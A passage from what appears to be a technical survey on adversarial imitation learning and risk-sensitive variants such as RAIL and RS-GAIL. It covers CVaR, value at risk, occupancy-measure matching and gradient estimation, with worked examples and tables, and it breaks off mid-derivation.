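Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtain the faster rate for adversarial imitation by adding two penalties to the objective. The first penalises the average squared reward over the expert's and the learner's visits, and the second keeps the policy close to a reference policy. If the reference chooses all actions with equal probability, the second penalty amounts to GAIL's entropy term. Both penalties give the objective curvature. An average over N recordings is typically wrong by about 1/√N, and curvature near the optimum reduces the effect of this error on the objective from about 1/√N to about its square, 1/N.

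The table shows how the required data grows as the permitted error ε shrinks, with all other factors held fixed.

| Method | Expert | Error measured in | Demonstrations | Practice runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning (Foster and colleagues) | Deterministic | Total reward | 1/ε | None |
| Cloning (Foster and colleagues) | Random | Total reward | 1/ε² | None |
| Li and colleagues | Any | Total reward | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
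| Zhou and colleagues | Any | Regularised objective | 1/ε | 1/ε |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because a policy can do well on the regularised objective and still differ from the expert. GAIL's entropy term similarly keeps the learner slightly more random than the expert. Zhou and colleagues state that their rates do not imply the same savings for ordinary imitation.

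Imitation methods have come to need much less practice in the environment since 2016. Li and colleagues' method learns a model of the environment from its own runs and uses the model to train the policy. The scores below are averages over three training runs with 64 demonstrations.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,451 |
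| Walker | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 5,816 |

On the humanoid, the new method needed only about 90,000 steps of practice. GAIL matched a stronger humanoid expert in 2016, but it used 75 million steps. Its low score here may therefore be due more to a shorter training run than to a limit of GAIL itself.

### Learning from states alone

Many recordings do not include actions. A video of someone walking shows positions but not the forces in the muscles. Generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAIfO), which Torabi, Warnell and Stone introduced in 2018, therefore gives the discriminator pairs of successive states (s,s′) instead of pairs of state and action. The learner then matches

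d(s,s′) = Σₐ d(s,a) P(s′|s,a)

and the rest of the training loop stays the same. On the toy road nothing is lost, because a car that moves to the edge must have had a driver who glanced away. In the car with the lane-keeping system, every action leads to the centre, so the states reveal nothing about the driver's actions. This is harmless if the cost depends only on position, but not if glancing away is itself costly.

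A discriminator that is given only single states has even less information to distinguish the learner from the expert. Bergerault and colleagues construct a two-player game in which the learned policies visit every state exactly as often as the experts, yet earn −1 per step while the experts earn 2/3 on average. This is possible because the rewards depend on the moves between states, and different moves can produce the same visit frequencies. In practice, the loss in performance is often small. Orsini and colleagues found that demonstrations without actions worked almost as well as complete ones.

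Roboticists use this idea heavily in the form of *adversarial motion priors* (AMP). The discriminator compares short pieces of a robot's movement with reference motions, and its output becomes one part of the reward. A second, hand-written part specifies the task, such as walking at a certain speed. The robot can therefore learn how to move from the reference motions without copying the expert's whole behaviour. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning with Selective Adversarial Motion Prior* (2026) applies such a prior selectively to a humanoid with several gaits.

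The discriminator's inputs determine what the robot imitates. Motion priors usually compare visible movement, which makes a gait look natural but does not directly teach balance. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead used quantities such as the motion of the centre of mass and the contact forces at the feet, taken from computed reference motions. Compared with AMP, the strongest existing method tested, the ADP humanoid withstood pushes 16.7% stronger at a success rate of 80%, and its average recovery time was 47.9% shorter.

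Language models learn mainly by cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and training minimises the logarithmic loss that Foster and colleagues analyse. In their simplified text-generation experiments, imitation quality was largely independent of length, though less clearly so than on the control tasks. Adversarial training can supplement cloning, as in *Right in the Right Way*. The learner can practise without a physical simulator, since the next state is the old text plus the new piece.

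### When agents can exploit one another

When a single learner matches how often the expert visits each state, its score doesn't depend on how it would act in states it never enters. But with several agents, another agent can lead it into those states.

Bergerault and colleagues study experts in a *Nash equilibrium*, where no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. They measure the learned policies by the *Nash gap*, the most any one agent could gain by such a change. Suppose two expert drivers never cut in on each other because each knows the other would not give way. The recordings then contain no attempts to cut in. Learned drivers may match the recordings exactly and still give way when another car cuts in, so a driver could gain by cutting in.

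If the experts visit every state with some probability, matching their state-action visits exactly recovers their policies everywhere, and the Nash gap is zero. The gap can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), as fast as the largest gap possible, if the experts leave some states unvisited. In that case, a perfect score on GAIL's objective gives no useful limit on how far an opponent can exploit the learner. Calculating a tight lower bound on the gap is intractable in general, even when the rewards and dynamics are known.

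The guarantee holds again if each expert has a *dominant strategy*, a policy that is best whatever the others do. For n agents, the Nash gap is then at most of the order nε/(1 − γ)². Here ε is the cloning error, the average sum of absolute differences between an expert's action probabilities and its clone's. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is 2 for two agents with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, compared with a maximum possible gap of 20. Bergerault and colleagues extend the result to games in which an agent's best response changes only gradually as the others change their policies, and argue that standard regularisation encourages this.

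## Why matching occupancy measures can leave risk unmatched

A learner that visits each state and action as often as the expert has the same expected total cost. But Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. Planning for the worst possible outcome is not practical either, since a car that had to rule out every crash could never drive. Measures of risk lie between the average and the worst case. A learner that matches the expert's visits may still differ from it in risk, depending on how exact the match is and whether the expert chooses actions based on the past as well as the current state.

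### Variance, value at risk and conditional value at risk

Suppose ten test drives have total costs of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 7 and 15. The mean is 4. The *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, is 16.2.

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the total cost that a run exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(C) = min { z : P(C > z) ≤ α }

With α = 0.2, at most two of the ten drives may cost more than the value at risk, which is therefore 4. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average total cost over the worst fraction α of trajectories. The worst two drives cost 7 and 15, so the CVaR is 11.

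The boundary of the tail can fall inside a run. With α = 0.25 the tail contains two and a half drives, so the drive that cost 4 counts half, and the CVaR is (15 + 7 + 2)/2.5 = 9.6. A common shortcut, which averages all runs at or above the value at risk, would count that drive in full and give 8.7. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers discrete distributions like this one, which arise when the costs come from a finite sample of runs.

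The table also includes the two sets of ten runs from the introduction, one with every run at 4 and the other with nine runs at 2 and one at 22.

| Total costs | Mean | Variance | VaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | VaR, α = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 15 | 4 | 16.2 | 7 | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Nine at 2, one at 22 | 4 | 36 | 2 | 22 | 2 | 12 |

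### Two other ways to write CVaR

The definition of CVaR refers to a tail, which seems to require finding the value at risk first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved that a single minimisation gives both:

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of [ ν + E[(C − ν)₊]/α ]

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. We can think of ν as money set aside before the run, and of 1/α as the price of each unit by which the run's cost exceeds it. For the ten drives with α = 0.2, setting aside nothing gives 20, setting aside 2 gives 13, and setting aside 15 gives 15. Any amount from 4 to 7 gives the minimum, 11. The lower end of that interval is the value at risk.

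The formula works because raising ν by a small amount adds that amount to the total and subtracts P(C > ν)/α times as much. Raising ν therefore lowers the total as long as more than a fraction α of the runs exceed ν.

CVaR is also a mean over reweighted trajectories. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, build their method on this *dual form*:

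CVaR_α(C) = max over ζ of E[ ζ(τ) C(τ) ], with 0 ≤ ζ(τ) ≤ 1/α and E[ζ(τ)] = 1

Each trajectory τ receives a weight ζ(τ), and the weights average 1. The maximum puts as much weight as possible on the trajectories with the highest cost. In the example, the two worst drives have weight 5 and the others have weight 0, which gives (5 × 7 + 5 × 15)/10 = 11. Majumdar and Pavone interpret measures of this type as protection against wrong probabilities. CVaR is the expected cost when the assumed probabilities are wrong in the most harmful way, with no trajectory more than 1/α times as likely as assumed.

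Counting visits with these weights gives a *distorted occupancy measure* d_ζ, and CVaR is its product with the costs:

CVaR_α(C) = Σₛ,ₐ d_ζ(s,a) c(s,a)

This has the same form as the expected total cost, but it counts only visits from the worst runs. The ordinary occupancy measure sums visits over all runs, so it does not show how they divide between the worst runs and the rest. The distorted measure also depends on the cost function, because the costs determine which runs are the worst.

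### An exact match with a stationary expert

None of this matters if the expert follows one fixed rule π_E(a|s) and the learner, which also follows a fixed rule, matches its occupancy measure exactly. Since an occupancy measure determines the stationary policy behind it, the learner then takes each action with the same probability as the expert in every state the expert visits. The probability of a trajectory is

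p(τ) = p₀(s₀) π(a₀|s₀) P(s₁|s₀,a₀) π(a₁|s₁) P(s₂|s₁,a₁) ...

The environment sets the starting probabilities and the transitions, and the two policies agree in every state the expert visits, so each trajectory has the same probability under both. For any cost function, the total cost therefore has the same distribution under both policies, and every measure of risk has the same value.

Without an entropy term, GAIL's objective is therefore sufficient in this ideal case, even though it compares only average visits.

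### A small gap in visits and a large gap in the tail

In practice, training does not match occupancy measures exactly. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) reported in *RAIL* that, on simulated robots, GAIL's policies often had heavier tails of high total cost than their experts. The inexact match can explain this difference, but memory cannot, because the experts were trained networks that chose actions from the current state alone.

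In an example where each run has a single step, the expert always holds the steering wheel at 0 degrees. One learner turns it by 1 degree in one run out of ten and otherwise copies the expert. Another turns it by 0.1 degrees in every run. The cost is the size of the angle, so the expert's cost is always zero.

| Learner | Wasserstein distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
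|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree in one run out of ten | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.1 degrees in every run | 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The Wasserstein distance is an average, so it treats the first learner's rare large error and the second's constant small one as equal, although the first learner's CVaR is ten times as high. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the original form of GAIL minimises, is even much lower for the first learner, because the second never does exactly what the expert does. If the first learner turned the wheel by 50 degrees instead of 1, its divergence would still be 0.07, but its CVaR would be 50.

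The example works for any α and any Wasserstein distance δ. Let the learner stray by δ/α with probability α. The distance between the two sets of visits is then α × δ/α = δ. The worst fraction α of runs consists entirely of errors, so the CVaR gap is δ/α. This proves a simple case of Theorem 3 of Lacotte and colleagues. Let Δ be the largest amount by which the learner's CVaR can exceed the expert's, over all environments, all learners whose occupancy measure is within a Wasserstein distance δ of the expert's, and all cost functions with a slope of at most 1. Then

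Δ ≥ δ/α

At α = 0.05, the gap in the tail can be at least 20 times the gap in visits. By comparison, the gap in expected total cost under the same cost functions is at most δ.

Lacotte and colleagues prove the theorem by comparing whole trajectories. They define the distance between two trajectories as the discounted sum of the distances between their steps. If each step's cost has a slope of at most 1, so does the total cost as a function of the trajectory. Therefore, two policies whose trajectory distributions are within δ of each other also have occupancy measures within δ. Lacotte and colleagues then use an existing theorem on risk measures to obtain a pair of such distributions whose CVaRs differ by at least δ/α.

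The theorem describes the worst case, and the learner with the constant small error shows that a particular gap can be much smaller. Matching the distribution of total cost instead of the visits limits the CVaR gap. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, prove that the gap is at most 1/α times the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of total reward, and the same holds for costs. If we sort the runs of each policy by cost and pair them by rank, the Wasserstein distance is the average difference over all pairs. The CVaR gap is at most the average difference over the worst fraction α of pairs. That average is largest when the whole difference is in that fraction, and it is then 1/α times the Wasserstein distance.

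No such limit holds for the distance between visits. Suppose a run has two steps, each with a choice between an action of cost 0 and an action of cost 1, and the distance between these actions is 1. The expert tosses a coin to choose its first action. One action shifts the car sideways by 0.01 and the other does not, so the expert can use the car's position to choose the opposite action at the second step. Its total cost is always 1. A learner that ignores the shift and tosses a coin at both steps has a CVaR of 1.5 at α = 0.5, a gap of 0.5. The Wasserstein distance between their visits is only 0.005, because moving a quarter of the runs by 0.01 in each direction makes the visits equal. The CVaR gap is therefore 100 times the distance, although 1/α is only 2. A smaller shift makes the ratio larger. With no shift, the expert would have to remember its first action to choose the opposite one.

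### An expert with memory

People's actions often depend on the past as well as the current situation. A driver who has lost time, for example, may take risks they would otherwise avoid. A memoryless learner can still match the occupancy measure of such an expert. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states that, with discounting, every policy has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure, even if the original policy depends on the past.

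Discounting matters because it keeps the visit counts finite. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives a counterexample without discounting. In a problem that has a single state and never ends, a policy picks one of two actions with equal probability at the first step and then takes the first action forever, so it takes the second action 0.5 times on average. A memoryless policy can't match this average because it takes the second action either never or infinitely often.

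Even when a counterpart exists, its risk can differ. For example, consider a problem with one state, two steps and no discounting, in which one action costs 0 and the other costs 1. The expert tosses a fair coin to choose an action and repeats that action at the second step, so its total cost is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The learner tosses a new coin at each step, so its total cost is 0 with probability 0.25, 1 with probability 0.5 and 2 with probability 0.25.

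| | Expert, one toss | Learner, two tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the free action | 1 | 1 |
| Visits to the costly action | 1 | 1 |
| Mean total cost | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Visits to the free action in the worst half of runs | 0 | 0.5 |
| Visits to the costly action in the worst half of runs | 2 | 1.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Because the occupancy measures are identical, even a perfect discriminator can only guess if it sees one state-action pair at a time. The distorted occupancy measures differ because the expert's costly actions all fall in the same runs. The difference grows with the length of the run. Over 100 steps, the expert's total cost is 0 or 100, with a standard deviation of 50, while the learner's total stays near 50, with a standard deviation of 5. At α = 0.5, the expert's CVaR is 100 and the learner's is about 54.

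In this example, the learner is safer than the expert. The learner is riskier if the expert instead uses its memory to even out costs, for example by alternating between the free action and the costly one. The expert's total cost over two steps is then always 1, so its variance is 0 and its CVaR is 1. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure still has a CVaR of 1.5.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some problems no memoryless policy can reproduce the expert's distribution, even if its rule may change from one time step to the next. Restated in terms of costs and driving, their example begins with traffic that costs 1 or nothing, with equal probability. Either way, the driver reaches the same junction at the next step and chooses between a free road and a road that costs 1. The expert takes the free road after a delay and the costly road otherwise, so its total cost is always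 1. A memoryless driver takes the costly road with some probability q, whatever the traffic was like. The possible totals are then:

- 0 with probability (1 − q)/2
- 1 with probability 1/2
- 2 with probability q/2

In half of the runs, the learner's total differs from the expert's by 1, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.5 for every q. If the learner only had to be as safe as the expert, it could use q = 0, which keeps its total from exceeding 1, but it would then visit the costly road less often than the expert. Matching the expert's visits requires q = 0.5, which raises the CVaR at α = 0.5 from the expert's 1 to 1.5.

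An expert who cares about the tail has a reason to use memory of this kind. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the policy with the lowest CVaR generally depends on the past, and that remembering the cost so far is enough. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) adds a rounded version of this running cost to the state, so that the occupancy measure of the enlarged problem contains the distribution of total cost. In the coin example, a discriminator given the running cost could distinguish the expert, who always incurs a cost again after incurring one, from the learner, who does so only half the time. GAIL cannot add this information directly because it does not have the cost function. Policies with memory are one remedy, but they also need a cost or reward to track.

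### Why researchers chose CVaR, and what it ignores

According to Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, the most popular criteria in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning are CVaR and the mean combined with the variance. Variance penalises unusually good runs as well as bad ones. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on which of four equally likely disturbances occurs, with one whose cost is 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances. The first controller does better under one disturbance and equally well under the others. But the sum of mean and variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimised this sum would choose the second.

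Value at risk does not measure how bad the tail is. At α = 0.1, it rates nine runs with a cost of 2 and one with a cost of 22 as safer than ten runs with a cost of 4. Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example at α = 0.3, where value at risk is 1.99 for a controller with a 20% chance of a cost of ten billion and 2 for one whose cost never exceeds 3. The first controller therefore ranks as safer under value at risk, but not under CVaR.

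Value at risk can also miss risks that appear when losses are combined. Suppose each of two independent robots has an 8% chance of an accident that costs 100. At α = 0.1, each has a value at risk of 0. The chance of at least one accident is about 15%, so the value at risk of the pair is 100. The CVaR is 80 for each robot and about 106 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160. The CVaR of a combination is never greater than the sum of the CVaRs of its parts. Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced value at risk with CVaR for market risk.

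CVaR is also easier to minimise than value at risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev cite work showing that value at risk, when estimated from samples, can have many local minima. With CVaR, a learner can adjust its decisions and ν together, and the problem is convex if the loss is convex in the decisions. This condition holds for a portfolio of shares but generally not for the weights of a neural network policy, so imitation learning can use the formula but has no guarantee of finding the best policy.

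These differences largely disappear if total costs follow a normal distribution. At α = 0.1, value at risk is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and CVaR is 1.75 above it, so among policies with the same mean, the one with the lowest variance also has the lowest value at risk and CVaR. Santara and colleagues chose CVaR partly because it also works for non-normal distributions. Variance and value at risk can be computed for those too, but they measure the risk of rare crashes poorly.

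CVaR depends only on the tail, so two policies can have the same CVaR and very different means. Risk-sensitive imitation therefore uses CVaR alongside the mean. CVaR also averages within the tail, so at α = 0.2, two worst drives at 11 each give the same CVaR as two at 7 and 15. A smaller α would reveal the drive at 15 but leave fewer runs for estimating the average. With 100 trajectories and α = 0.05, the estimate depends on only the five worst.

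Another limitation is that CVaR of the total cost assesses risk only from the start of the run, which Majumdar and Pavone show can lead to inconsistent decisions. Suppose a car will end up on one of two roads with equal probability. On the first road, the total cost is 20, 0 or 0, each equally likely. On the second, it is always 10. At α = 2/3, CVaR is the mean of the worst two thirds of outcomes, which is 10 on either road. Before the trip, however, there are six equally likely outcomes, and the worst four are 20, 10, 10 and 10, so the CVaR is 12.5. A passenger who accepts a CVaR of up to 10 would refuse the trip at the start but accept it once the car was on either road. Majumdar and Pavone recommend reapplying the risk measure at each step to what lies ahead, which removes the inconsistency but gives a number that is harder to interpret.

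All three measures also need a cost function. Without one, there is no way to identify which of an imitation learner's runs belong to the tail, so any method that adds CVaR to GAIL needs a substitute for the expert's cost.

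## Adding a tail penalty to GAIL (RAIL)

Risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), introduced by Santara and colleagues, takes the missing cost from the discriminator. GAIL already trains its policy on the cost log D at every step. RAIL sums these costs along each trajectory and penalises the average of the worst totals. The learner has no access to the true cost, so RAIL can make real failures rarer only if the discriminator ranks trajectories roughly as the true cost would.

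### The objective

The total cost that the discriminator assigns to a trajectory is

C_D(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ log D(sₜ,aₜ)

Santara and colleagues allow any increasing function of D in place of the logarithm, while Lacotte and colleagues use log D when they analyse RAIL. The objective is GAIL's objective plus λ times the CVaR of this total:

minimise over π: max over D of { Σₛ,ₐ [ d_π log D + d_E log(1 − D) ] + λ CVaR_α(C_D) } − βH(π)

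With λ = 0, RAIL reduces to GAIL. Santara and colleagues set a confidence level of 0.9, which corresponds to α = 0.1, so the penalty covers the worst tenth of trajectories. After a coarse search, they chose λ = 0.25 for the reaching arm and Walker, 0.5 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and 0.75 for the humanoid. Choosing λ by its effect on real failures would require the true cost, or at least a way to recognise a failure.

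The tail of C_D can differ from the tail of the true cost. GAIL's optimal discriminator assigns no more cost to an accident than to ordinary driving if the learner and the expert have that accident equally often, but it assigns a high cost to a harmless habit that only the learner has. The discriminator also changes every round, so a trajectory can enter or leave the tail even when the driving is unchanged.

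GAIL's bias towards long runs also affects the tail. With D at one half and γ = 0.99, a run of 100 steps has a total cost of −44 and a run of 1,000 steps has a total cost of −69, so the shorter run counts as worse. On Hopper, the short runs in the tail are falls, and the penalty would apply to them even with an untrained discriminator. In a task that ends when the agent reaches its goal, the tail would instead contain the quickest successes.

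### One round of training

RAIL uses the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev to turn CVaR into a minimisation over a threshold ν, which it then trains alongside the two networks. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and compute C_D for every trajectory.
2. Estimate the tail term as ν plus 1/α times the average excess (C_D − ν)₊.
3. Adjust the discriminator by one gradient step that increases the whole objective, including the tail term.
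4. Adjust the policy by one TRPO step that decreases it.
5. Adjust ν by one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01.

The derivative for step 5 is 1 − P(C_D ≥ ν)/α. If 15 of 100 trajectories exceed the threshold, the derivative is −0.5 and ν rises by 0.005. If only 5 exceed it, ν falls by the same amount. If exactly 10 exceed it, ν does not change.

These steps are small compared with the totals that ν has to track. ν can fall by at most 0.01 per round and rise by at most 0.09. If the average of log D drifts from −0.69 to −0.79 during training, the totals of long runs fall by about 10 at γ = 0.99. ν then needs about 1,000 rounds to catch up, while Santara and colleagues trained for between 200 and 1,500 rounds. Until ν catches up, few or no trajectories exceed the threshold, and the tail penalty has little or no effect on the policy. A simple remedy is to recompute ν in every round by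 sorting the trajectories by their totals. With 100 trajectories and α = 0.1, ν is the eleventh-highest total. Lacotte and colleagues also re-estimate the threshold in each round of their method.

RAIL's gradients follow *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014). Their algorithm minimises the expected cost while keeping CVaR below a chosen limit. In it, ν changes fastest, the policy more slowly, and λ slowest. The weight λ rises while CVaR is above the limit and falls while it is below, so nobody has to pick it by hand. Chow and Ghavamzadeh prove that the algorithm converges to a local solution when the cost is known and fixed. The proof does not cover RAIL, because RAIL's λ is fixed and its cost changes.

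Treating ν as a training variable also changes the problem slightly. In the objective above, each discriminator D has its own best ν. In the version that RAIL trains, ν is chosen before maximising over D, which can raise the value but not lower it. The minimax theorem does not guarantee that the two values are equal, because the tail term is not concave in D.

### The policy gradient and its ten trajectories

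For a fixed threshold and discriminator, a change in the policy's weights θ alters the probability p(τ) of each trajectory but not its cost. The derivative of the tail term is therefore

(1/α) Σ_τ ∇p(τ) (C_D(τ) − ν)₊ = (1/α) E[ ∇log p(τ) (C_D(τ) − ν)₊ ]

because ∇p = p ∇log p. The environment's probabilities do not depend on θ, so ∇log p(τ) is just the sum of ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) over the run. The best threshold shifts as the policy changes, but at the minimum over ν a small shift has no first-order effect. For N sampled trajectories, the estimate is

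(1/(αN)) Σᵢ (C_D(τᵢ) − ν)₊ ∇log p(τᵢ)

Every trajectory at or below the threshold has a factor of zero. In the earlier example of ten drives with α = 0.2 and a threshold of 4, only the drives with costs of 7 and 15 have nonzero factors. Their excesses are 3 and 11, so the worst drive has 79% of the weight.

With 100 trajectories and α = 0.1, the tail term is estimated from only about ten trajectories. Santara and colleagues kept Ho and Ermon's other settings, which on the larger robots meant 50,000 state-action pairs per round. If each trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, that is 50 trajectories, with five in the tail. In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) note that the estimate effectively averages over αN samples, so its variance is high when α is small. The estimate is also biased because the threshold comes from the same sample, and they show that this bias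 shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst tenth of runs, without subtracting ν from their costs, can give an estimate that is wrong by any amount, however large the sample. For example, suppose a policy crashes in 20% of runs, and each crash costs 20 while other runs cost nothing. At α = 0.1 the CVaR is 20, and it stays at 20 if crashes become slightly more or less common, so the correct gradient is zero. Without subtracting ν, the method instead gives 200 times the gradient of the crash probability.

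The zero is correct, but it does not help the learner. A policy that reduced its crashes from 20% to 15% would get the same tail penalty, because the worst tenth of its runs would still all be crashes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the gradient vanishes when all runs in the tail have equal returns, and introduces the term "blindness to success" for the related problem that the policy learns nothing from good runs outside the tail. These problems affect RAIL less than a method that optimises CVaR alone, because RAIL's GAIL term uses every trajectory. Lacotte and colleagues also ran 100 rounds of plain GAIL before training with RAIL, to keep it from getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

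In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) try to use the discarded runs. They keep every trajectory but cap its return. In terms of costs, they raise every total below the threshold to the threshold. The ten drives then have eight totals of 4, one of 7 and one of 15, with an average of 5.4. Relative to that average, the eight good drives have a cost of −1.4, so the policy update makes them more likely. Mead and colleagues prove that the best policy for these capped returns also has the best CVaR, provided the threshold is that of the best policy, which they have to estimate during training.

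Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, instead use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. They learn these quantiles step by step from all the data and add the resulting gradient to the standard CVaR gradient. In their tests, this substantially improved on the standard gradient alone.

A third option is to replace CVaR with an upper bound that needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026) did this in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* after finding that CVaR estimates were unstable for small tails. At α = 0.1 the bound is μ + 3σ, and neither value at risk nor CVaR can exceed it. For the ten drives, the bound is 16.1 and the CVaR is 15. For nine runs with a cost of 2 and one with a cost of 22, both are 22. The estimate uses all the trajectories, but the bound is too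 conservative for many distributions.

These methods were designed for rewards or costs that stay fixed during training. Mead and colleagues, for instance, update their threshold gradually from round to round, so it could lag behind RAIL's changing cost, just as ν does.

### The error in the discriminator's gradient

The discriminator also needs the derivative of the tail term. Santara and colleagues begin correctly, with the average derivative of C_D over the tail, and then apply the chain rule. This requires the derivative of a trajectory's total cost with respect to the cost function c. Their equation A.3 gives it as

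Σₜ γᵗ = (1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ)

where L is the length of the run. Lacotte and colleagues point out that this is a single number and does not seem to be correct. A cost function has a separate value for each pair of state and action, so the derivative needs an entry for each pair. The entry for (s,a) is the discounted number of times that the trajectory visits that pair. Equation A.3 adds all the entries together.

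The sum doesn't show which of the learner's actions the discriminator should penalize more. For example, if the car brushes the kerb in one tail run and brakes for no reason in another of equal length, both runs have the same value in A.3, about 100 for long runs at γ = 0.99.

For a discriminator with weights w, Lacotte and colleagues derive the correct form:

∇_w CVaR_α(C_D) = (1/α) E[ 1{C_D(τ) ≥ ν} Σₜ γᵗ ∇_w log D(sₜ,aₜ) ]

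where the indicator 1{...} is 1 for trajectories in the tail and 0 for the others. The derivative of log D now stays inside the sum over time, so each step of the run changes the discriminator's output for that step's own state and action. When this is added to GAIL's gradient, an ordinary trajectory has weight 1 and a trajectory in the tail has weight 1 + λ/α. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1 that is 6, so the worst ten of 100 trajectories make up 40% of the learner's side of the discriminator's training data.

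Lacotte and colleagues used the corrected gradient when they tested RAIL. The error in the appendix may not have affected the original experiments, because automatic differentiation of the tail estimate would produce the correct gradient. The policy and threshold gradients in the same appendix are correct. The two-page version that Santara and colleagues published in 2018 omits the derivations.

### A safer learner than the expert

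Santara and colleagues set out to reduce tail risk "irrespective of the expert's risk preferences". The expert's recordings enter the objective only through the ordinary visits d_E, and the tail penalty applies to the learner alone. Lazzati and Metelli describe RAIL as matching the expectation while optimising the CVaR. Lacotte and colleagues object that RAIL therefore ignores the expert's own risk.

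The effect on imitation shows up in the optimal discriminator. With d_ζ as the learner's distorted occupancy measure, the derivative of the objective for each pair is zero when

D(s,a) = (d_π + λd_ζ) / (d_π + λd_ζ + d_E)

so visits in the tail count extra against the learner. In the earlier one-state example, the expert chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the learner already does the same, with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. GAIL's discriminator would give one half for both actions. RAIL's maximisation over D also rewards a high cost for some tenth of the learner's runs, and the second action is the cheaper place to put it because the expert takes it less often. The outputs become 0.5 and 0.78, which correspond to costs of −0.69 and −0.25, and the policy update makes the second action rarer.

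Without an entropy term, the objective is lowest when the learner takes the first action with a probability of about 0.90. With λ = 0.25, that probability is about 0.86. If the tail included all runs (α = 1), the minimum would be at 0.80 for any λ, so the shift away from 0.80 comes from the focus on the worst runs. It does not depend on the true cost. If the second action is braking for an obstacle, the tail penalty makes RAIL's ideal learner more dangerous, because it brakes about half as often as the expert.

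Even if the discriminator matched the true cost, RAIL's objective could still differ from the expert's. Suppose a driver can take a motorway, which has a cost of 2 on nine trips out of ten and 22 on the tenth, or a back road, which always has a cost of 5. The motorway has the lower mean, 4, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 22. A driver who cares only about the average takes the motorway, while an agent that minimises the mean plus λ times CVaR takes the back road for any λ above about 0.06. Someone who wants a faithful model of the driver would count that as an error, though a passenger might prefer it. In RAIL, the GAIL term pulls the learner towards the motorway, and the balance depends on λ, which the user sets without reference to the expert.

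RAIL has an advantage when demonstrations are scarce, because it does not have to estimate the expert's tail. Santara and colleagues used 25 expert trajectories for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, and 18 for the reaching arm. The worst tenth of 25 trajectories is only two and a half. The learner's tail is easier to estimate, since the learner can always run more trajectories in the simulator.

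## Matching the expert's tail as well as its average (RS-GAIL)

RAIL lowers the learner's tail cost without regard to the expert's. Risk-sensitive GAIL (RS-GAIL), the method of Lacotte and colleagues, instead uses the expert's tail as the standard. The stated goal is the lowest expected total cost among policies whose CVaR is no higher than the expert's:

minimise over π: E_π[C] subject to CVaR_α(C | π) ≤ CVaR_α(C | π_E)

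In the earlier example of two routes at α = 0.1, the motorway has a mean cost of 4 and a CVaR of 22, and the back road always costs 5. If the expert takes the back road, the learner must too, because any chance of taking the motorway would raise its CVaR above 5. If the expert takes the motorway, the CVaR limit is 22, and the learner takes the motorway because its mean is lower. The learner therefore copies the expert in both cases, whereas an agent that minimises the mean plus a fixed multiple of CVaR picks the same route whichever one the expert takes.

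Lacotte and colleagues note that the expert solves this problem. This is true only if no policy with an equally good tail has a lower mean than the expert, so an expert who performs poorly would not solve it.

### From a constraint to a worst case over costs

The derivation first replaces the constraint with a weight λ, which an opponent chooses after seeing the policy:

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0: E_π[C] − E_E[C] + λ [ CVaR_α(C | π) − CVaR_α(C | π_E) ]

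If the learner's tail is worse than the expert's, the opponent can make the expression arbitrarily large by raising λ. Otherwise λ = 0 is a best choice for the opponent, and only the difference in means remains. This problem therefore has the same solutions as the original one.

The learner does not know the cost function, so the next step takes the worst case over all of them. It is convenient to write the mean plus λ times CVaR, computed with the cost function c, as a single score:

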